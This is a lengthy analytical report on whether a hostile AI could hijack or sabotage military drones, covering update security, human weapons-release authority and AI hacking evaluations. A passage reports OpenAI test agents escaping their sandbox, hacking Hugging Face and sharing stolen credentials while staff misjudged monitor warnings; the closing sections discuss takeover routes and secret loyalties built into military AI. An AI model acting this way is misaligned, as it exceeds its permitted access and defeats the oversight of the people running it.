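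The documents were not classified, and the low price suggests that the hacker did not know who might want them. He had apparently found the captain's computer by searching the internet for vulnerable routers, not for drones. Recorded Future's researchers talked to him and reported that he also boasted of watching video from a Predator off Florida, but the company did not confirm this. Stealing the documents did not give him even that much access to a drone, because they came from an officer's computer and not from the drone or its ground station.

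Such documents could still help someone plan an attack. Course books may describe the equipment that technicians connect to the aircraft, and an attacker could use a list of names to choose whom to send a convincing email. An intruder who wanted to imitate an update for a maintenance computer would first have to know what a real one looked like. Nobody has shown that a buyer used the Reaper documents to plan an attack.

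### How quickly to update

An army that installs fewer updates because they may be dangerous, or tests each one for months, risks losing drones that a prompt update would have saved. Quantum's drones had worked well in Ukraine for months, but in late 2022 they began to crash on the way back from missions. Engineers found that Russian forces were jamming the satellite signals that the drones used to navigate. The company wrote software that served as an additional pilot and let crews land the drone by hand with a game controller, according to Wirtualna Polska's *Ukraińskie drony nagle zaczęły spadać na ziemię*. Ukraine would have lost more drones for every week that extra testing delayed this software.

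Sending out updates quickly can cause failures even without an intruder. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update was a data file specifying what the company's program should look for. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages but did not do so with these files. Armed forces could make the same mistake with maps and threat files, which seem less dangerous than software and change more often.

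In ap Verlag's *Vier Wahrheiten über Updates in der IT, die sich selbst widersprechen*, Nadine Riederer, who heads the German IT company Avision, recommends updating critical systems quickly and less exposed ones in stages, after testing each update in a test environment and preparing a way to restore the old version. This is sensible for offices but doesn't resolve how quickly to update drones, because drones at the front most need quick updates against new jamming, and their crews also have the most to lose from a bad update.

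Staged installation is still the best compromise for most updates. A unit with 100 drones might update five, fly them for two days, and then update the rest. If the new version makes drones crash, the unit loses at most five. Staging catches mistakes better than sabotage, because malware can be set to stay inactive until a date when all 100 drones have it. Keeping some drones on the previous version for longer would prevent one bad file from stopping the whole fleet, but those drones would remain exposed to any weakness the update was meant to fix.

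Some checks take almost no time, so urgency doesn't justify skipping them. A computer can verify a signature in a fraction of a second, and a customer can phone the supplier, on a number it already has, to ask whether an unexpected update is genuine. Testing how the update behaves takes longer, and a commander may reasonably cut that short when drones are crashing. The Bundeswehr faced no such emergency in October, and according to Der Spiegel, it needed only to notice that nobody had announced the file.

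## Would human authority over weapons release stop a hostile AI?

Armed drones rely on a person to decide before a weapon fires, just as the Bundeswehr relied on somebody to notice the false update. Weapons-release authority is the right of a named person, under rules, to order a weapon fired. A hostile AI would have to deceive that person or find a way to fire the weapon without them.

### Who does what in a Reaper strike

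Before take-off, ground staff load the missiles and pull out the safety pins. Once the Reaper is over its target area, the crew and intelligence analysts study the picture to identify who or what is there. A commander with weapons-release authority judges whether the rules of engagement allow a strike and how many civilians it might harm, often with a military lawyer's advice. If troops nearby have asked for the strike, a trained controller among them gives the final clearance. The pilot then arms the missile and pulls the trigger, while the sensor operator holds the laser on the target.

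| Step | Who usually does it | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Load the missiles and remove the pins | Ground staff | Physical work on the aircraft |
| Identify the target | Drone crew, analysts, sometimes soldiers nearby | Rules |
| Approve the strike | A commander, or a controller with a commander's permission | Rules |
| Arm and fire | Pilot | Controls in the station, which software turns into messages |
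| Guide a laser-guided missile | Sensor operator | Software, and a clear view of the target |

A Reaper pilot's trigger is physical, but like the throttle lever it only produces a digital message that the aircraft acts on. Arming works the same way. In a crewed fighter, the pilot can use a switch to keep power from the weapons, but a Reaper has nobody aboard to do this.

The commander's approval reaches the crew by radio or text chat, and no public description of the Reaper suggests that the missile checks for it. A crew that fired without approval might face a court martial, but the missile would still launch.

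An intruder can therefore fire a missile in two ways. It can defeat the link's authentication or work from inside the ground station to send weapon commands that the aircraft accepts, and then keep the laser on a target. Or it can trick the human operators into firing the missile.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on the subject is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. The directive requires designs that leave "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the people who command and operate the weapons.

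The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It permits both semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them. Three senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Weapons that defend bases, ships or drones against incoming missiles and other equipment are exempt if an operator supervises them. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

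The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It lists cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes of failure. Designers must include protection against tampering and cyberattack that is appropriate to the harm an intruder could cause. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator for new input.

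These are sensible requirements, but they don't guarantee a secure weapon. The GAO review found programmes that had left known weaknesses unfixed. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, including laser-guided ones, so it doesn't cover the Hellfire missile in an ordinary Reaper strike. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't apply to the CIA either, which has also used armed drones.

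Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new edition a missed opportunity to clear up the old one's ambiguities, and the Arms Control Association noted that it again did not explain "appropriate levels". Without a definition, it is hard to say which weapon would fail the requirement. Some flexibility is useful, though, because a crew defending a ship against a dozen missiles can't deliberate as long as a crew watching a house.

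American policy began to change in April 2026, when the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg later reviewed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes humans as initiating actions now and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

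The difference between approving and monitoring matters most when a link fails. An intruder who jams the link prevents a strike if the weapon needs approval, but if the operator can only veto, the weapon goes ahead and the operator can't stop it. Engineers can avoid this by making the weapon break off whenever it loses contact, but it would then be useless wherever the enemy jams.

In June, Donald Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story, adds that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in September, but no new edition of the policy, Directive 3000.09, appears to have been published by early December.

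Others wanted smaller changes. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has begun to reorganise. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, but he does not expect it to exist for about a year (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported the first deadlines on 2 December.

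### A rule and a lock

Directive 3000.09 is a rule, so it works only if people follow it. A lock, such as the permissive action link on many nuclear weapons, also stops people who would break the rule.

In the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them for use by allied aircraft, with only a few American guards to stop an unauthorised launch. In June 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links for these weapons. Each link sits inside the weapon and blocks its arming circuits until someone enters the right code. The crew receives the code only with an authorised order to use the weapon, so a disloyal crew or a thief could not arm it.

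Suppose the lock takes a six-digit code and disables the weapon after ten wrong attempts. There are a million possible codes, so a thief who guesses has one chance in 100,000 of finding the right one before the weapon is disabled. Designers also bury the lock inside the weapon, so that anyone trying to cut around it is likely to damage parts the weapon needs.

Not every nuclear power uses such locks. The crew of a British missile submarine could physically launch without a code from London, so Britain relies on discipline and on requiring several officers to act together. A lock also works only if people manage its code properly. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years set the launch code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, because commanders worried more about delay than about an unauthorised launch. The Air Force denies this.

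No public description of the Hellfire mentions a comparable lock. A nuclear weapon may sit in storage for decades, and a single unauthorised use could destroy a city. A Reaper crew may have only seconds before a target drives behind a building, and soldiers under fire could die while somebody looked for a code. Armed forces also use far more conventional missiles than they have nuclear weapons, so they would have many more codes to manage. Most commanders see a missile failing to fire when needed as a greater danger than somebody stealing control of it.

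A modern lock could be quicker. The commander's own device could sign each approval, much as a supplier signs an update, and include the target area and an expiry time. A small separate computer beside the missile rack would block the release of any weapon without a valid signature. Malware in the ground station could not produce one, because the private key would never be there. The hardware would then enforce the requirement for the commander's approval, but the system would add more keys to guard and another part that could fail in combat. It would not prevent a strike on the wrong people if the commander signed the order.

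### Why people might stop it

The best argument for human authority is that an attacker has to deceive several people at once. The crew sees the drone's video, analysts may have pictures from another aircraft or intercepted phone calls, and a soldier on the ground can look at the target. Suppose a false target has a one-in-two chance of fooling each of three people. If each person has separate evidence, it will fool all three only one time in eight. If they all rely on the same video, whatever fools one will probably fool the others, and the chance rises towards one in two.

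People can also recognise that something makes no sense even when nobody has prepared them for it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

A hostile AI that managed to launch a Reaper's missiles would find it hard to do so again. The aircraft carries only a few, and people have to refuel it, load new missiles and remove the pins. The Bundeswehr grounded its Quantum Systems drones over a file that reportedly never reached an aircraft, so an air force would very probably ground its Reapers after a launch that no crew had ordered. Malware can't load a missile, so the need for people to rearm the aircraft is the most dependable human safeguard. However, it would take longer to protect anyone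 if the AI had tricked a crew into ordering the strike, because the launch would look normal.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Nobody had tampered with the system, but the two cases are good evidence of how trained crews behave when a machine gives them false information.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base, and the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

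A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. It also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace around them. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

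On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had falsely detected a ballistic missile. By later accounts, the crew readied the launchers without realising that the system was in an automatic mode, and it fired by itself.

A person approved the shot at the Tornado, but the approval was no safeguard because the crew had only the computer's mistaken information. If those accounts are right, nobody meant to approve the shot at the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in that phase of the war, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Those numbers alone should have led a crew to suspect that an unknown aircraft was friendly.

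The soldiers who shot down the Tornado in 2003 had little time, one source of data and poor contact with headquarters. Those conditions arose by chance, but an intruder could create them deliberately by cutting some of a unit's links and falsifying the data sent over the others. False maps and threat files on a planning computer could mislead a commander in a similar way.

Having more time to decide helps, but it doesn't guarantee a correct decision. On 29 August 2021 an American Reaper killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after drone crews and analysts had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours. They thought he was preparing a bomb attack. An Air Force investigation blamed poor communication and a tendency to read each new piece of evidence as confirmation. People approved this strike on the basis of genuine video, so an intruder who understood what a unit expected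 to see might not have to falsify much.

### Stolen identities and changeable settings

An intruder who can't deceive a commander might impersonate one. An order from a real account looks genuine whoever sends it, just as a drone accepts an order made with a stolen key. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on abuse of its Claude AI models, describes criminals who used one stolen developer token, a kind of digital pass, to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Military networks that carry strike approvals should be harder to enter than a company's cloud. Crews can also demand a code from a printed list or confirm an unusual order over a separate radio, though they may skip these steps when rushed.

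Human approval is even weaker when it exists only as a software setting. Patriot crews could approve each shot or switch to a mode in which the system fired automatically. Anyone who can alter a drone's program can remove any instruction to wait for approval. The operator might still see an approval button on the screen and not know that it no longer worked.

Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can operate in both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes generally needs the senior review, and commanders may not modify a weapon to avoid that review. Since 8 September 2026, people have also had to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Reviewing these changes should catch some mistakes by programmers and their AI tools, but it would not catch an intruder who altered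 the program after the review, as happened at SolarWinds.

A separate release circuit would be safer, provided nobody could reprogram it through the drone's main computer. Flying reconnaissance missions without missiles would be safer still.

### Weapons that choose after launch

Some weapons need no human approval to attack after launch, so an intruder would not have to forge it. Such weapons predate today's AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and attacks radars that match its stored descriptions.

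On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports on a New York Times investigation based on interviews with Ukrainian air-defence commanders and the team that examined the wreckage. They said operators sent the drone towards the petrol station, and its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

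Wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks on the city contained small Nvidia computers but no radio antennas. The missing antennas alone are weak evidence of AI, since a drone can fly to stored coordinates without it. The computers provide better evidence. They were unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain pictures the drone used to navigate and the code for selecting which objects to attack. The officials belong to one side in the war, and independent experts would need the code to confirm their reading. But the account is detailed, and it fits what Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser, reported three days before the strike about another Molniya, which had a camera and computer but no control antenna.

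The drone "picked its own target" only within an area that people chose, using software they had trained to look for certain objects. An aviation specialist in Kharkiv called it a preprogrammed tool. It would still count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, because an operator who specifies only a general class of objects, such as propane tanks, has not selected a target. An American version would have needed the senior review.

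The other example comes from Anthropic's September report, as described in The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). A small group of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of FPV attack drones, which they called DronDoc or Serafim. A small language model on each drone would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. Another program would steer the drone to its target by camera and trigger the explosion. The software could select targets without a human, and one of its target categories was "person". The developers trained it on battlefield footage from Ukraine to classify what it detected as friendly or enemy.

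Work on the swarm began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic later blocked the accounts. The developers said they had funding from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* (2026), they loaded the software onto real circuit boards for testing, but it is unclear whether they ever flew it. LB.ua's *Росіяни використали Claude для створення системи автономного рою ударних дронів* (2026) reports no confirmed use in combat.

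All these accounts originate with Anthropic, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The company could see what the developers typed and what Claude wrote, so it had good evidence of the project's aims but poor evidence of whether the drones would have worked. The Molniya is therefore much stronger evidence that such weapons are in use.

With either weapon, human authority ends at launch. A drone without a radio can't receive a hijacker's orders in flight, but its own side can't call it back either. A hostile AI would have to change the target list, the stored pictures or the program before launch, then let the soldiers launch the drones as usual. In the DronDoc design, swapping the friendly and enemy categories could make the drones attack the side that launched them.

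### Scharre's argument for a human in the loop

Paul Scharre predicted this kind of danger in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to the introduction to his *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). He argued that a person who must authorise each engagement may not prevent the first mistake but can stop the next one.

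Scharre used the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon can do before someone corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon is, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how soon a person can intervene. Suppose a fault makes a drone with eight missiles attack the wrong targets. An operator who has to approve each launch would stop after seeing the first missile hit a school bus, but an autonomous drone could fire all eight. Identical drones usually have identical faults, so 50 of them could fire 400 missiles. Scharre warned that hacking, among other causes, could make large numbers of autonomous weapons attack their own side.

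The Patriot cases partly support him. Each error destroyed one aircraft, and people then had a chance to investigate. But a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18 ten days after the loss of the Tornado, so human control had limited the damage without correcting the system.

Human authority is less likely to stop a hacked drone than a malfunctioning one, because an intruder may hide the drone's mistakes from the crew, as Stuxnet's developers hid its effects with false readings. Scharre noted that his argument assumes an operator with enough information to make a real decision, not one who approves as a formality. If an intruder controlled the crew's video, the crew might see a destroyed missile launcher when the drone had actually hit a bus, and approve the next strike.

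The deception would eventually fail, because soldiers, reporters or another aircraft would see the bus. Human approval would still limit the damage, but only once the crew learned the truth through a channel the intruder did not control. A commander can shorten that delay by requiring a second source before each strike and using a different aircraft to check the result before approving the next strike.

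The Molniya has no operator to deceive. Each drone carries one warhead, so a single altered drone can do less damage than a fully armed Reaper. But the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia flew in a wave of about six, none of which was transmitting. If all of them had carried the same altered software, the people who launched them could not have seen the mistake or stopped any of the attacks.

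## What AI systems can do against these defences

To alter a drone's software before launch, a hostile AI would first have to break into a computer used to write, store or load it. The public evidence on whether AI systems can do this comes mostly from tests on simulated networks and from one real break-in in July 2026.

### Three practice networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. To measure hacking ability, it builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and lets a model attack them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

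In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test range that simulates an office network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that Mythos Preview had failed in April, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates operational technology, the computers that control machinery. Computers also control drones, so this result is more relevant here than the one on the office network. However, both ranges were small, and the models started inside them with no defenders to evade.

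AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December AISI announced that two models had solved it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

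AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, and again there were no human defenders. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than intended, though without login credentials. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers its results a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

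### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own rules for judging how dangerous its models are. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

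The main evidence is that Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system, both hardened against attack, and turned them into working attacks. Neither is a weapon, but military support computers also run commercial software, including the infected ones at Creech, which ran Windows.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but the security company Irregular also tested Astra, using real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, roughly two to four times GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

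None of the targets in these tests was a classified weapons network, and no public result shows how an AI would do against one. However, military networks aren't necessarily harder to break into than Zero Energy. In one test that GAO reviewed, two people took full control of an American weapon system in a day.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. According to an OpenAI technical report, the agents began getting around that isolation on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

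Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, where they shared tools, files and login credentials. A separate analysis of the board by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

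The agents were trying to complete their test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material. They had no known intent to harm anyone, but the incident is relevant to a hostile AI because they pursued a goal by means their operators had tried to block.

On 27 June a monitoring tool warned OpenAI's staff of suspicious activity by agents in an earlier test, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down and added protections, but resumed testing two days later. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. The staff had a working detector but misjudged its warnings, like the weapon operators who ignored an alarm that was always red.

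OpenAI later built a test with similar temptations. In runs that imitated the original conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. On 28 September, however, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These findings are compatible because a model can learn to stay within one kind of boundary and still cross another. AISI's finding is more worrying for drone makers, since a supplier's update gave access to the Bundeswehr's servers.

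### The command link

An AI's speed is little help against a properly authenticated link, because a 128-bit authentication code has far too many possible values to guess. An AI would do better to look for mistakes in the software around the cipher, as Liang and colleagues' system did in two open-source autopilots. The code for certified military equipment is usually not public, so the AI would first have to steal the software or obtain a device to study.

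AI may also weaken some ciphers themselves. On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. It called these discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. But in a joint statement with two other US bodies, it said recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Steve Povolny, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, thought the two statements were about different questions, because the NSA was also concerned about enemies who record encrypted data now to decrypt it years later.

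That delay matters less for a command link than for most secrets, because a ten-year-old order cannot be used to steer a drone. Old reconnaissance video may still be sensitive. Quantum computers mainly threaten public-key methods, such as the RSA signatures on software updates. A link is less exposed if its two ends share a secret key that technicians loaded by hand.

Even with a flaw to exploit or a key, an AI system would need a transmitter that can reach the aircraft. A system running in a data centre has no transmitter near the battlefield, so it would have to take over someone else's. The most useful would be the one at the drone's own ground station, which also holds the keys.

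### The air gap and the supplier

OpenAI's test environment was connected to an internal service that supplied software, so it was not air-gapped, and the agents got out through that service. The incident is good evidence that a capable AI can abuse a restricted connection, but it is not evidence about computers with no connection at all.

An AI could still help with malware that has to work alone behind an air gap. Stuxnet's developers had to study the Iranian plant in detail, and an AI with stolen plans might do similar work faster. The malware could include a small language model to make decisions, like the one Russian freelancers designed for their drone swarm. A maintenance laptop couldn't run anything like Astra, though, so the malware would be much less capable than the AI that wrote it.

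Someone also has to carry the drive across, but that person needn't be an accomplice. Staff at bases like Creech moved drives between computers as part of their job, so an AI that had infected the computer where they collected map updates could wait for one of them to do it.

The supplier is an easier target than the flight network. Among large British organisations, 88 per cent of the incidents the NCSC counted began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or flaws in remote-access services. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that AI makes such attacks cheaper and faster. A drone manufacturer has a website, email, employee accounts and probably remote access, while a properly isolated flight network has none of these. AI therefore helps attackers most before the software reaches the base.

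### The people

An AI can impersonate people on a large scale. It could write to every employee of a supplier at once, in each person's language and with details from their work, and imitate a manager's voice on the phone. The same methods might help it deceive a crew or a commander with weapons-release authority. They are less useful when the crew asks for a code from a printed list, because the AI would have to get the code from someone who has seen the list.

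An AI also can't fuel a Reaper or load its missiles, so it would depend on ground staff before every mission. It might trick people into doing other physical jobs. The Russian volunteers who delivered explosive goggles to drone units apparently didn't know what was inside, and an AI could in principle arrange a similar delivery with stolen money and a convincing story.

### How barriers add up

Suppose an AI must get past a supplier's network, a customer's check on updates and a commander's approval, and each barrier fails one time in ten (an invented figure). If the barriers fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). Over 1,000 independent attempts, the AI has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

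Now suppose that one stolen credential, such as an administrator's password, gets the AI past two of the barriers. Those two then count as a single barrier, and the success rate rises to one in 100.

| Attempts before defenders stop the AI | Chance of success, three independent barriers | Chance of success, one credential defeats two barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
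| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Early detection helps in both cases. If the barriers are independent, defenders who notice the attack and stop it after 20 attempts cut the AI's chance of success from 63 per cent to 2 per cent. If one credential defeats two of the barriers, the AI still has an 18 per cent chance. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face incident and recommended overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. Before July, many of its test environments shared one credential.

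The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. Against Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so the outcome depended much more on the model's ability than on luck. An AI that fails because it lacks a secret key will fail for the same reason on all 1,000 attempts. Attempts on 1,000 different suppliers would fit the assumption better, because each company makes its own mistakes.

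### Would an AI go after weapons at all?

Some writers doubt that an AI could beat well-run defences. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that established security practices, such as giving each program only the access it needs, can keep even advanced AI under human control. They explicitly leave out military AI, so their argument applies to drones only by analogy. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against their argument, because a leading AI company failed to contain its own agents. But the company failed partly because it neglected the kind of practice they recommend.

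In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the American research institute RAND concluded that an AI trying to wipe out humanity would need, among other things, control of important physical systems and a way to keep running without human maintenance. They did not rule out extinction. An AI could do serious harm short of extinction with armed drones without fully meeting either condition, so their conclusion is only partly reassuring here.

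Others expect a hostile AI to avoid armies, at least at first. Holden Karnofsky, who has funded work on AI risk, suggests in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could recruit people through deception, threats or promises, and have them rent servers and buy property for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, imagines in *AGI Ruin* (2022) an AI that works through commercial laboratories and a helper who doesn't know whom he is helping. Yudkowsky's AI is far more capable than any that AISI has tested. Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on such a capable AI, and hired people could also handle the fuel, drives and antennas.

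The behaviour of the Hugging Face agents gives this view some support. They used passwords that people had carelessly left on the internet, and went after whatever seemed likely to help with their task. A hostile AI that chose its targets the same way would probably find money and computing power easier to steal than a Reaper, because the drone's first unexplained launch would alert an air force. It might still attack drones to ground them, which is much easier than flying them. One malicious file kept the Bundeswehr's Quantum Systems drones on the ground for up to three weeks.

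*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a way to seize automated forces that avoids most of these barriers. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots, so that they pass every security test and later act for that person. The paper is mainly about people who use AI to take power. Coups have always needed soldiers willing to carry them out. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. A leader with an army of obedient machines would not face that refusal.

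A hostile AI could use the same route if it helped to write or train the software for such robots. The armed forces would install the software themselves and give it valid keys, so the AI would not have to forge an order or cross an air gap. This is the strongest reason to take AI seizure of weapons seriously, but it applies to forces that mostly don't exist yet. A Reaper still needs two crews and a ground team, and the autonomous Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia each carried one warhead and flew once.

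Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments audit AI systems for secret loyalties and buy the AI for critical systems from several independent companies. Audits may miss a loyalty that appears only in a rare situation, much as tests miss malware set for a later date. If four companies each supplied a quarter of a country's drones, a hidden loyalty in one company's software would affect only that quarter, but the armed forces would have to protect four suppliers from intruders.
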